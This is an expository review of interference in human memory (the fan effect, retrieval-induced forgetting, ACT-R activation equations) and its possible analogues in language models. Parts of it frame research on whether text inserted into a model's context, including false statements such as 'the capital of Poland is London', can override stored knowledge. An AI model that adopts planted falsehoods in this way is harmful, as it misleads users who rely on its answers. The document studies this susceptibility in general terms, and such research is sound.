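# Interference among associated facts in language models: errors and manipulation by context

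## What interference between facts means, and the two questions

In the study of memory, interference means that recall slows down or fails because other memories are linked to the same or a similar cue. Suppose a man knows one fact about a woman named Nora Feld, that she lives in Leeds. Now suppose he also learns nine others, such as that she grew up in Cork, works in Hull and trained as a surveyor. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people who know more facts about someone answer a question like "Where does she live?" more slowly and make more mistakes, even if they have heard the answer just as often. Language models also associate many facts with the same name, some learned in training and some taken from the text that comes with a question. They might have the same problem, and someone who controls part of that text might be able to exploit it.

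### Terms from the study of memory

A cue is whatever recall starts from, which here is a name but could be a place or a date. An association links the cue to something learned with it. The number of facts associated with a cue is its fan, so "Nora Feld" has a fan of one in the first case and ten in the second. The fan effect is the slower or less accurate retrieval of a fact as the fan of its cues grows. Arnould's terminology entry *cue-overload principle* gives the general rule that a cue tied to a large amount of information is less likely to bring back any specific piece of it. The strength of a single fact is how readily it comes to mind, and it grows with how often and how recently the person met that fact.

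A person can still have a memory that interference stops them from recalling. MacLeod's handbook chapter *Interference theory* separates interference from inhibition, a hypothetical process that weakens the wanted memory itself. "Interference" refers to either the observed impairment of recall or the conflict that causes it. The man may therefore still have the fact about Leeds even though he says "Cork". Likewise, a language model's wrong answer is poor evidence that the right one is missing.

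Interference can come from facts learned before or after the one a person is trying to recall. In proactive interference, earlier facts impair recall of later ones. MacLeod traces its study to John Bergström, who in 1893 timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each. He then rearranged the piles, reshuffled the deck and had them sort it again. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often reverted to the old arrangement. The slowing almost disappeared when the second deck had different words or pictures, so tiredness could not explain it. In retroactive interference, later facts impair recall of earlier ones. Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker showed this in 1900 with lists of paired nonsense syllables. People who studied a second list remembered the first list worse than people who did nothing in between.

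Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, apply both terms to language models, using the example of a patient whose blood pressure staff record repeatedly during a twelve-hour emergency visit. When the model is asked for the current reading, all the earlier readings compete with the correct answer, which is proactive interference. When it is asked for the initial reading, all the later ones compete, which is retroactive interference. A model that gives an outdated reading as the current one makes an old-value error, meaning it answers with a superseded value of the right variable. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that wrong answers in tests of this kind tend to be earlier values of the same item.

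### What a language model holds, and where

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It does this by assigning a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Question answering works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely continuation, and "Darwin" is likely to follow "Charles".

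These probabilities serve much the same purpose as response times in experiments on people. A standard model uses as many layers of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, so timing a single answer reveals little. The probabilities can show competition even when the answer stays right. Suppose a model gives "Leeds" 0.95 and "Cork" 0.01 when it has one fact about Nora Feld, and 0.55 and 0.40 when it has ten. It would answer "Leeds" both times, but the natural logarithm of the odds between the two towns has dropped from about 4.6 to 0.3, and below zero it would answer "Cork". Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, used token probabilities to measure a model's uncertainty in recall. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, used log-odds in a recognition test,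 in which the model reads a list of pairs and then judges whether probes are old or new. Probes from the list are called targets and the rest are called foils. The hardest foils recombine parts of studied pairs. Judging a foil to be old is a false alarm.

A language model can draw the facts in its answer from its weights or from its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that it learns facts in the process. A model that learns to continue "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" correctly has learned something about Virginia Woolf. A model's stored knowledge is what it holds in its weights. The context is the text that the model receives with a question, such as a pasted document, the earlier conversation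 or search results. Reading the context does not change the weights.

To study one source, an experimenter has to keep the other out. Cao and colleagues did this by inventing identifiers for objects and locations, so that no training text could have supplied the pairings. New training can also erode what earlier training stored in the weights, regardless of what is in the context. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Chattaraj and Raj distinguish it from interference among items that a model reads together.

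The model uses the earlier tokens in its context through attention. For the current position it computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each earlier position it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It scores each key by its similarity to the query and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A position with score *s* gets the weight e^*s* divided by the sum of e^score over all the earlier positions. The model then takes the weighted average of the values.

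Because the weights add up to one, giving more weight to rivals leaves less for the target. In an invented example, the passage about Leeds scores 4 and each rival scores 2. Leeds gets 88% of the weight against one rival and 45% against nine. If the nine rivals resemble the query less and score 0, Leeds gets 86%. If Leeds scored 10 points higher than each rival, the nine together would get less than 0.1%. Interference is therefore possible but not inevitable. Real models run many attention operations side by side in each of many layers, and training can widen the gaps between scores, so only experiments can show how much the rivals matter.

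### The two questions

The first question is whether language models fail more often when a cue is associated with many competing facts. The second is whether text in the context can change an answer through that competition.

Answering yes to the second question requires more than showing that models take answers from their context. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studies prompts that state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" shows context override, meaning that it has taken an answer from the context in place of a conflicting one from stored knowledge. That might happen just as easily for a country about which the model has learned almost nothing else, and then rivalry among stored facts would play no part. If the context were exploiting interference, the same inserted text would change more answers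 where the cue has more rivals, or stronger ones, all else being equal. Or a text with no false statements, such as a true paragraph about Nora Feld's childhood in Cork, would be enough to change the answer from Leeds.

Manipulation here means a change of answer caused by text that should not have changed it. A legitimate correction changes the answer through the same mechanism. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained before the 2026 final may have Argentina stored as world champions, and a sentence in the prompt reporting that Spain won the final should override that. The sentence about London has much the same form but should not override what the model has stored. Whether a sentence should change the answer depends on whether it is true, where it came from and what the user asked for, and nothing in the mechanics of attention marks one sentence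 as a correction and the other as a falsehood.

The same answer can be correct or wrong depending only on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) pairs a question about who directed a little-known film with a sentence that names the wrong director. Giving that name is correct if the model is told to answer only from the document, but an error if it is told to use its own knowledge. An experiment that rewards a model for following its document therefore measures override, and its result should not be called manipulation.

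The model must also have a stored answer for a false statement to change. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked their questions without any false statement, several of the smaller models could not name the author of a single book in the set. How readily these models accept a false author is therefore weak evidence of how well stored facts resist false statements.

### Fan, strength and similarity

The first question is hard to test by comparing a model's accuracy on entities with many known facts and entities with few. Famous people and places have many recorded facts, but they also appear more often in training text, which gives the model more chances to learn each fact. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*. They turned entries from knowledge graphs, which are databases that record facts as links between entities,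 into statements and asked models to judge each true or false. Models recognized a larger share of the facts about entities with more links. Sahu and colleagues suggest this is because such entities appear more often in the training data.

A fan effect could still be present, even though this result looks like the reverse of one. Extra exposure could strengthen each fact more than the added competing facts weaken it, and the comparison would show only the net effect. To isolate the fan effect, a researcher has to compare entities with different numbers of facts, while keeping exposure to the tested fact the same.

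That is hard to arrange, partly because strength concerns how often people, or the model, have met a particular fact, while the usual measures indicate how often people meet the entity the fact is about. Jeripity Venkata uses the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, and Fouilhé and colleagues use how common its name is in ordinary text. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) distinguishes the popularity of the entity in the question, the popularity of the correct answer, and how often the two occur together. How often they occur together tracked accuracy best when the other two were held constant.

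Interference also depends on how strong the competing facts are. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes cases where more frequent knowledge crowds out less frequent knowledge and the model produces a falsehood. One dominant competing fact is enough to cause this, so a cue with a fan of two can be harder than a cue with a fan of ten if one of the two facts is far stronger and the question is about the weaker one.

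Similarity between facts is a separate matter. Of the nine other facts about Nora Feld, the ones about Cork and Hull could pass for an answer to a question about where she lives, but the one about bees could not. Edward Robinson found a similar effect in 1920, in an experiment that MacLeod recounts. People studied four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spent three minutes on another activity. Studying more four-digit numbers made them considerably worse at recalling the first ones, but multiplying numbers or studying consonants or poetry did not. Robinson later doubted that similarity could be measured well enough to study it properly.

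Modern work uses numerical measures of likeness between texts, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, give fan and similarity separate terms in one formula. Leaving out the effect of an item's position in a list, it reads

d′ = d′₀ − *a* ln(*f*) − *γ* √*K* *s̄*

Here d′ measures how well a memory system distinguishes the target from its competitors, and d′₀ is its value without interference. The fan is *f*, the number of competitors is *K*, and *s̄* is their average similarity to the cue, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *γ* express how sensitive the system is to each source of interference. In an experiment with 112 people, Guo and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 8.2% when competitors were dissimilar and 23.1% when they were similar. A study that raises fan by adding near-duplicates of the target changes both terms at once, so its result cannot be attributed to fan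 alone.

The kinds of evidence differ in how well they can separate these factors. Experiments on people can assign facts to names at random, which isolates the effect of fan in people. Filling a model's context with invented names gives researchers the same control over a model, but only for facts in the context. For facts in the weights, they mostly have to use famous and obscure entities as training left them, so strength varies along with fan. Tests that contradict stored knowledge with a false sentence in the context measure how often the model follows the context, but they bear on interference only if they also vary the rival answers. Measurements inside a model can detect a rival answer getting stronger before it appears in the output. Failures in document search and in the memories of AI agents show whether interference matters in systems that people use, although the search step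 may have missed the fact before the language model read anything.

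## Experiments on human memory: the fan effect and retrieval-induced forgetting

### People in places

Most later work on the fan effect follows an experiment that the psychologist John Anderson published in 1974. Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, describes how people memorized 26 sentences such as "A doctor is in the bank" and "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three of the sentences, and this number was its fan. If the lawyer was in the church and the park, and a fireman was also in the park, then the lawyer and the park each had a fan of two. The participants answered questions such as "Where are the lawyers?" and "Who is in the park?" until they made no mistakes, so poor learning is unlikely to explain their later results.

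They then saw sentences on a screen and pressed one key for those they had studied and another for those they had not. The unstudied sentences (foils), such as "The doctor is in the park", were new combinations of people and places from the studied sentences. The table gives the mean response times in seconds.

| Probe | Facts about the place | One fact about the person | Two facts about the person | Three facts about the person |
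|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1.111 | 1.174 | 1.222 |
| Target | 2 | 1.167 | 1.198 | 1.222 |
| Target | 3 | 1.153 | 1.233 | 1.357 |
| Foil | 1 | 1.197 | 1.221 | 1.264 |
| Foil | 2 | 1.250 | 1.356 | 1.291 |
| Foil | 3 | 1.262 | 1.471 | 1.465 |

People took about a quarter of a second longer to recognize a target when the person and the place each had three facts than when each had one. They took about a tenth of a second longer on average to reject foils than to recognize targets. Response times generally rose with the number of facts about the person and with the number about the place, but not at every step. When the place had two facts, people rejected foils faster if the person had three facts than if the person had two.

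The participants made few errors. Anderson attributes most of them to the pressure to be quick, since people typically corrected themselves as soon as they had pressed the wrong key. In this experiment, a larger fan mainly delayed correct answers. Results from other experiments differ on whether it also limits the accuracy people can reach when given enough time. Cao and colleagues cite Schneider and Anderson (2012), who measured accuracy against the time people had to respond. Accuracy rose more slowly for high-fan pairs but reached the same final level. In data from Wickelgren and Corbett (1977), the final level was also lower for high-fan pairs. People can at least partly make up for interference by taking longer, but a language model that has to answer in one token cannot.

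A possible weakness of the original procedure is that listing all of the lawyer's locations makes it obvious how many there are. Link, Frassinelli and colleagues (2026) removed that clue in *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*. Their participants learned 24 Dutch sentences by answering one multiple-choice question at a time, so nobody had to list the facts under a cue. The fan effect still appeared, both in the laboratory and online, with people making more errors when a place had four facts than when it had two.

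In their second experiment, Link and colleagues built each fan from different words with similar meanings instead of repeating the same word. They chose the words using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns these vectors from which words occur near each other in ordinary text. People were slower and less accurate on items with larger fans. Facts can therefore interfere without sharing a name, which makes it harder to count how many facts compete with a given one.

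The 1974 design also confounds fan with strength. When people study all of a person's facts equally often, each new fact reduces the others' share of the total study trials. Anderson separated the two by varying how often people studied each fact. Suppose people study two facts about a lawyer three times each, and four facts about a farmer, one of them three times and the others once. The farmer fact studied three times then has the same share as each lawyer fact, three out of six, although the farmer has twice the fan. In comparisons like this, fan had little or no effect on recognition time. When fan was equal, people recognized a fact studied three times much faster than a fact studied once.

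Unpublished work in Anderson's laboratory suggested that how quickly people retrieve a fact depends on how often they have studied it relative to its rivals. People responded more slowly to a fact they had studied four times if they had studied its one rival eight times than if they had studied the rival twice. Anderson proposed that a cue divides a limited amount of activation among its facts in proportion to their strength, an idea that his later model, ACT-R, expresses in equations. On this view, the stronger an extra fact is, the more it interferes with retrieval of the others.

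To explain how people reject foils, Anderson proposed that they wait for a connection between the person and the place to come to mind, and say no if none does. He and King tested this using pairs of sentences that shared a subject, such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer". People judged whether a verb and a noun came from the same sentence. "Touched" and "lawyer" came from different sentences, but the doctor links them. Such foils took much longer to reject, and were wrongly accepted more often, than foils from sentences with different subjects. The shared subject made no difference to targets. People can therefore wrongly accept a foil because of an indirect link between two facts, even when they remember both facts correctly.

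### Invented facts about real people

Anderson had made up all of those facts for his experiments. In *Interference with Real World Knowledge*, Lewis and Anderson (1976) asked whether learning false facts would also slow people's responses to facts they had known for years. This interference is the closest human parallel to context disturbing a language model's stored knowledge.

The experiment used 20 public figures and two true facts about each, such as that George Washington crossed the Delaware and that Napoleon was an emperor. Swapping the second halves of these sentences produced 40 "fantasy facts", including "George Washington wrote Tom Sawyer" and "Napoleon Bonaparte was from India". Each figure was given zero to four of these. Participants read every fantasy fact three times, as a description of a fictional world, and wrote a short continuation each time. In the test, they had to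 answer "true" to any statement that was true in the real or the fictional world, and "false" to everything else.

The more fantasy facts people had learned about a figure, the longer they took to confirm a true one. This trend was clear among the 23 participants whose data Lewis and Anderson kept (*p* < 0.001). They measured it using true facts whose wording had not appeared in any fantasy fact, so the name was the only shared cue. At every fan, people still responded much faster to true facts than to fantasy facts, as one would expect if years of exposure had strengthened the true ones. Errors also tended to increase with fan.

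The slowing has two possible explanations. People may store the true and fantasy facts together, so that they compete during the search. Or people may store them separately but sometimes search the wrong set first, which takes longer when that set contains more facts. The second explanation is plausible because participants had to accept both kinds of fact and could not know which kind was coming.

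Lewis and Anderson therefore ran a second experiment with 30 people, in which some blocks tested only true facts. Participants knew this, so they had no reason to search the fantasy facts in those blocks. Even so, 21 of the 30 were slower on figures with four fantasy facts than on figures with none. This evidence is weaker than in the first experiment, since the difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test (*t* = 1.97). In the mixed blocks, the difference was smaller relative to its variability (*t* = 1.47). Studying the fantasy facts twice as often had no detectable effect on the true ones, although a model based on strength predicts more interference.

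Lewis and Anderson also fitted both explanations to the mean times in all 32 conditions. With a shared store, four fantasy facts, each at the lower study frequency, add an estimated 100 milliseconds or so to the time it takes to verify a true fact, in either kind of block. With separate stores, the estimate is about 65 milliseconds in mixed blocks and only 12 when people expect true facts alone. The shared store accounted for 98% of the variation among the means and separate stores for 91%, but the shared store had twelve adjustable parameters and separate stores had nine. Some of the fitted values for the shared store were also strange, because they left no strength for anything people knew about Washington beyond the two facts in the test. Lewis and Anderson concluded that their data did not rule out either explanation.

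An earlier experiment by Slamecka (1966) found no such interference. After people learned new responses to words, they could still produce their old free associations just as often and quickly. Lewis and Anderson argue that their timing was more sensitive. If so, the effect on well-known facts is real but small, and a less sensitive measure may not detect it.

The experiment also differs from a test of whether people adopt a falsehood, because it showed that the fantasy facts impaired access to a different fact about Washington. Participants did not have to decide whether he really wrote *Tom Sawyer*, since the instructions made "true" the correct response to that sentence. The comparable finding in a language model would be that a false sentence about one of his attributes makes the model worse at recalling another, which differs from context override.

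Many of the fantasy facts contradicted what people knew, which might have caused the slowing. Peterson and Potts (1982) avoided such contradictions by teaching people obscure but true facts about famous figures. *Experience Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Reder, Paynter and colleagues, 2007) reports that the number of these facts also affected how long people took to verify what they already knew about the figure. So true statements can interfere with memory too. A true paragraph about Nora Feld's childhood could conceivably interfere with a model's recall of where she lives now.

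### The paradox of the expert

Smith, Adams and Schorr (1978) objected that if every new fact about a subject slows the recall of the others, experts should be especially slow to answer questions about their subject. Everyday experience supports this objection, as do some of Anderson's own measurements. He asked people to verify facts about familiar and less familiar politicians. Ted Kennedy and Birch Bayh were both US senators at the time, and people took 2.16 seconds to confirm this about Kennedy and 2.50 seconds about Bayh, although they presumably knew more about Kennedy. That comparison lacked controls, but Anderson reports that better controlled experiments gave the same result.

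Practice explains part of it. In another of Anderson's experiments, people learned sentences such as "The doctor hates the lawyer" and then judged them five days a week for five weeks, until they had seen each one 600 times. In one condition each word appeared in one sentence, and in the other each word appeared in two. People were slower at first to judge the sentences with shared words, but the curves fitted to both sets of times approached the same limit of 0.36 seconds. This suggests that the fan effect would disappear with enough practice, and an expert has met the central facts of a field far more than 600 times.

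Smith and colleagues favored another explanation, that the facts experts know fit together. They had people learn that Marty produced a sour note and realized his seam was split. Adding an unrelated third fact, that he painted an old barn, slowed recognition in the usual way. But when the third fact was that Marty played the damaged bagpipes, the three made sense as one episode and the slowing disappeared. *A fan effect in anaphor processing* cites a similar result by Myers and colleagues (1984), who found no fan effect when people could link the facts causally, such as a doctor going to the racetrack, studying the odds and making a selection.

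Lynne Reder suspected that the participants in Smith's experiment had found a shortcut. Someone who remembers that Marty was involved with bagpipes can accept any sentence about bagpipes and reject the rest, without recalling which sentences were on the list. Reder and Anderson (1980) tested this by changing the foils. Participants learned, for example, that a doctor went to the train station and heard the conductor call "All aboard". In some blocks the foils had nothing to do with trains, such as one about the doctor putting soap in the washer. As in Smith's experiment, these blocks showed no fan effect. In other blocks the foils fitted the theme, such as "The doctor got on the train", an action participants had studied with a different person. The shortcut no longer worked, and participants became much slower and showed a large fan effect.

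Reder and Ross then told people to judge whether a sentence was consistent with what they had studied. People who knew more facts on the theme were now faster, a result known as a negative fan effect. Reder and colleagues conclude that the earlier results were flat because people searched for the exact fact on some trials, where a larger fan slowed them, and judged plausibility on others, where a larger fan helped.

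Reder and colleagues consider the paradox solved because, they argue, experts do not search for an exact fact. This explanation works for judging statements but is less convincing when someone asks an expert for a particular date or dose, since many answers may be plausible and only one is right. Practice and good organization probably matter more in such cases.

Organization mattered in Reder and Anderson's data even when the foils forced people to search. Some participants learned a second theme about the doctor, who also ran five miles a day and bought new running shoes. Learning the running theme slowed their judgments about the train trip, but the number of running facts did not matter. So ten facts in two groups may interfere less than ten separate facts.

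The same distinction applies to tests of language models. The models that Sahu and colleagues tested were better at judging statements about entities with more recorded links, but exposure in training may not be the only reason. A model, like a person, might also judge a statement by how well it fits everything else it has learned about the entity. Additional facts would then help even if they interfered with exact recall. A model is less able to answer a question such as "Where does she live?" this way when the stored facts include other towns.

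### Objects that share a place

In *Mental Models and the Fan Effect*, Radvansky and Zacks (1991) found that interference could depend on what the facts had in common. In three experiments, people recognized facts about several objects in one place faster than facts about one object in several places. There was no fan effect when the objects shared a place.

Their explanation is that people remember situations and not just sentences. A situation model is a mental representation of the situation a text describes. A potted palm, a waste basket and a ceiling fan can all be in the same hotel, so one model holds all three facts and no other model competes with it. A pay phone in a barber shop, one in a city hall and one in a laundromat suggest three separate situations, each with its own model. Thinking of the pay phone brings all three models to mind, and two of them are irrelevant to any one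 question.

An experiment by Garnham (1982) provides independent evidence that people store situations. People who had heard that a hostess bought a mink coat from the furrier often believed they had heard that she bought it at the furrier's. The two sentences could easily describe the same event. People who had heard that she received a telegram from the furrier tended not to make the corresponding mistake, because the sender and recipient of a telegram are usually in different places.

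Radvansky, Zacks and Hasher (1996), in *Fact Retrieval in Younger and Older Adults*, repeated the comparison with 120 people, half aged around 19 or 20 and half around 70. A computer paired objects with places at random for each participant, so quirks of individual sentences are unlikely to explain the results. In both response times and errors, both age groups showed a fan effect when one object was in several places, but not when several objects were in one place. When one object was in several places, errors increased more steeply with fan in the older group than in the younger group, but response times did not.

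This is hard to explain with a theory in which a fact becomes harder to reach whenever its cue has more links. In such a theory, the hotel and the pay phone have the same number of links if each appears in three facts. Anderson and Reder (1999) answered that people need not give every cue the same weight. If they rely heavily on the object and only a little on the place, extra facts about the place will hardly slow them. Radvansky (1999) replied in *The Fan Effect* that this account does less well across a broader range of experiments, and that the explanation has to include how facts are organized into situations.

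Radvansky's position has the advantage of predicting in advance which cue will cause interference. Weights can reproduce the pattern, but without a separate reason for people to neglect the place, they mostly redescribe it. However, situation models don't easily explain Anderson's 1974 experiment, in which extra facts about a place slowed people down even though a lawyer and a fireman can be in the same park. One possible reason is that people move around, so participants may group facts by person when the sentences are about people and by place when they are about potted palms. That is plausible, but it makes the predictions depend on judgments about what counts as one situation.

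The number of facts stored under a cue predicts interference poorly unless one also knows how the facts are organized. Biographical facts in a language model's training data, such as someone's employer, profession and home town, often appear together in a coherent account rather than as unrelated sentences. Experiments with random pairs may therefore produce more interference than the same number of facts would cause in ordinary text.

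### Retrieval-induced forgetting

Recalling some of the facts associated with a cue can also make the others harder to recall, even if the number of facts stays the same. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork (1994) demonstrated this effect, called retrieval-induced forgetting, with a three-phase experiment in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*.

In the study phase, people read pairs of a category and one of its members, such as fruit–orange, fruit–banana and drink–scotch. In the practice phase, they recalled half of the members of half of the categories, three times each, from cues such as "fruit–or__". After about 20 minutes on an unrelated task, they saw each category name in a final test and tried to recall all its members.

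People recalled about 74% of the words they had practiced, such as orange. They recalled a baseline of about 49% of the words in categories they had not practiced at all, but only about 38% of the unpracticed words in practiced categories, such as banana. Practicing words like orange thus lowered recall of words like banana by about 11 percentage points. Time alone cannot explain the loss, because people had studied the baseline words just as long before the test. Recall fell more for strong members of a category, the ones that come to mind most readily, than for weak ones.

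Michael Anderson and his colleagues explain this by inhibition. When people try to recall orange, banana comes to mind too, and a control process suppresses it so that they can give the right answer. The suppression outlasts the practice phase and leaves banana harder to recall. Recall drops most for strong members of the category because they intrude most and therefore need the most suppression.

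A simpler explanation is competition. Practice strengthens the link between fruit and orange, so orange keeps coming to mind on the final test and blocks banana, even though the memory of banana itself is no weaker. This is essentially the fan effect with unequal strengths, and it matches John Anderson's finding that people become slower to recognize a fact when they have studied a competing fact more.

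Researchers have tried to distinguish inhibition from competition by changing the cue on the final test. If banana itself has become weaker, it should be harder to recall from any cue, whereas a strong link from fruit to orange should interfere only when the cue is fruit. Anderson and Spellman (1995) had people study words under headings such as red and food. Practicing red–blood made it harder to recall strawberry from the cue food, even though people had never studied strawberry under red, which favors inhibition. Defenders of competition reply that people may silently think of other cues while they search, including red, and blood would then block strawberry.

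In another test, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (2000) changed the type of practice by having some people complete "fr__–orange", so that they recalled the category instead of the word. Orange became easier to recall later, but banana did not become harder to recall. This again favors inhibition, since nothing competes with orange when orange is already on the screen. However, Raaijmakers and Jakab reported two experiments in 2012 in which the same kind of practice did cause forgetting. In *Rethinking Inhibition Theory* (2013), they argue that competition can account for the main findings, and that some results offered as proof of inhibition do not distinguish the theories. On their view, forgetting depends on how much practice strengthens the link from the category to the word, and an exercise can make a word easier to recall without strengthening that link very much.

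Jonker, Seli and MacLeod (2013), in *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context*, propose that neither inhibition nor blocking is necessary to explain the forgetting. They argue that switching from reading to recalling changes the context, meaning the circumstances and state of mind in which a person learns something. On the final test, the cue fruit brings back the context of the practice phase, where people saw orange but not banana. The cue drink brings back the context of the study phase, where they saw every drink on the list. The theory predicts that rereading will also cause forgetting if the context changes, and that people will recover the lost words if they first think back to the study phase. Jonker and colleagues' three experiments favored this account over inhibition.

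Murayama and colleagues (2014) combined the evidence on retrieval-induced forgetting in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. The results largely supported inhibition, but some were hard to reconcile with it, and the pattern often varied with the type of final test. The forgetting is therefore better established than its cause, and several mechanisms may contribute.

Some of these mechanisms could not operate in the same way in a language model. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so it cannot suppress a stored fact in later conversations. Within one conversation, however, the earlier answer remains in the context, where it could compete with later answers or make the model more likely to give them. Models that list several answers to one question also suppress those they have already given, whereas retrieval-induced forgetting affects competing items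 that were not retrieved.

### A related test in language models

Cao and colleagues tested language models for seven effects known from human memory, but not for retrieval-induced forgetting. A direct test would give a model several categories of facts, have it recall some facts from some of the categories, and then ask for all the facts. It would also need a condition in which the same answers appear in the context without the model recalling them, to distinguish an effect of retrieval from an effect of repeated text.

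Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, tested a related effect in language models. People who have watched someone drink white wine are more likely to forget the wine later if they correctly answered no to a question about red wine than if they correctly answered yes to one about white wine. Capuano and colleagues gave models a 62-sentence story about two students, Montse and Jordi, and asked them to verify statements about it. Some statements were true, and others attributed a fact to the wrong student. In the main experiments, the models then wrote web page code as a distraction before recalling as much of the story as they could.

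In a pilot with 40 conversations, ChatGPT-3.5 forgot more of the facts it had verified by saying no than by saying yes (*p* = 0.03). In 100 runs with GPT-4o mini, the difference was about one percentage point and just missed significance (*p* = 0.058). Llama 3 70B showed no effect. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B remembered nearly everything, which left little room for a difference to appear. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

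Llama 3 recalled the sentences it had verified better than unverified ones from the same story. In people, such a difference could reflect both better recall of the practiced facts and worse recall of the unpracticed ones. Capuano and colleagues' design cannot separate these two effects, because the unverified sentences were about the same two students as the verified ones. A second story with different characters, which the model read but did not answer questions about, would have provided a baseline.

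## Equations that predict interference: ACT-R, with a worked example

ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, is a computer model of human thinking, with separate modules for seeing, moving, keeping track of a goal and remembering facts. Its memory module builds on John Anderson's idea that a cue divides a limited amount of activation among the facts associated with it. The module's equations put fan and strength on one scale, so they can be used to calculate how much extra practice makes up for a given number of competing facts, and how a new competing fact should affect the answer.

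### Activation, and why fan enters as a logarithm

John Anderson, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, defines the activation of a fact *i* as

*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ *S*ⱼᵢ

Activation is how available the fact is at a given moment. The first term, *B*ᵢ, is the base-level activation, ACT-R's measure of strength, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used the fact. The sum adds support from the cues the person has in mind. Each cue *j* contributes its weight *W*ⱼ, its share of attention, multiplied by *S*ⱼᵢ, the strength of its association with the fact. By default, all cues have equal weights that add up to one, according to *Unit 5* (2005) of the ACT-R tutorial for model builders. A cue that is not part of the fact contributes nothing.

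Fan affects the association:

*S*ⱼᵢ = *S* − ln(fanⱼ)

The constant *S* is the association when the cue has only one fact, because ln(1) is zero. Each doubling of the fan lowers the association by 0.69, so going from one fact to two lowers it as much as going from two to four. Going from nine to ten lowers it by only 0.11.

The logarithm appears because ACT-R treats activation as an estimate of the log-odds that the person will need the fact. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, approximates the association as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of needing the fact when the cue is present to the probability of needing it in general. If a cue is linked to *n* facts and the person is equally likely to need any of them, the first probability is 1/*n*, and its logarithm is −ln(*n*). The second probability supplies the constant *S*. By this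 definition, *S* would be ln(26), or about 3.3, for the 26 sentences in Anderson's 1974 experiment, but modellers estimate it from data and usually get 1.5 to 2.

The base-level term has a similar origin. Anderson and Schooler (1991) studied how well the past occurrences of an item predict that someone will need it again, and found that the log-odds follow

*B*ᵢ = ln(Σₖ *a*ₖ^−0.5)

where *a*ₖ is the time since the *k*-th use. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has a base level of −2.3. Four uses at about that time would raise it to −0.9. When practice continues at a steady rate, the earlier uses also get older, and the base level rises by about half the logarithm of the number of uses.

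Two more equations turn activation into behaviour. The time to retrieve a fact is

*T*ᵢ = *F* e^(−*A*ᵢ)

and the probability of retrieving it at all is

*P*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^((*t* − *A*ᵢ)/*s*))

The factor *F* converts activation into seconds. The threshold *t* is the activation a fact needs to be retrieved. Activation fluctuates randomly, and *s* sets the size of the fluctuations, so a fact exactly at the threshold is retrieved half the time.

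### A worked example

Suppose someone who has studied "The lawyer is in the park" sees that sentence again. The cues "lawyer" and "park" each have a weight of 0.5. Let *B* = 0, *S* = 1.5, *F* = 1 second, *t* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.25. If each cue appears in one fact, both associations are 1.5 and the activation is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. Retrieval takes e^(−1.5) = 0.22 seconds and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4)) = 0.98. If each cue appears in three facts, both associations drop to 1.5 − 1.10 = 0.40, and so does the activation.

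| Facts about the lawyer | Facts about the park | Activation | Retrieval time (seconds) | Retrieval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The last two rows have the same time because, with equal weights, the time is proportional to the square root of the product of the two fans. A cue linked to few facts can therefore partly offset the slowdown from a cue linked to many.

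The fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.40 depends heavily on the threshold, which here lies just above the activation of the high-fan fact. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would leave the predicted times unchanged, but the same change in fan would then lower the probability only from almost 1 to 0.97. Anderson's participants made few errors, so a threshold that suited his experiment would have to be low. Response times alone are therefore of little use for predicting how many errors a larger fan should cause.

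### How much practice offsets a larger fan

In the example, raising both fans from one to three lowers activation by ln(3), or 1.10 units. Steady practice adds half the logarithm of the number of uses, so the person would need nine times as much practice to make up for the loss.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons of famous and obscure people. Suppose a famous person's name has ten times as many facts as an obscure person's, and each name has a weight of 0.5 in retrieval. The larger fan lowers activation by 0.5 × ln(10) = 1.15. If people have also met each fact ten times as often, activation rises by 1.15 and the two effects cancel. If they have met each fact a hundred times as often, recall is better for the famous person, even though the extra facts interfere as much as before. Sahu and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models.

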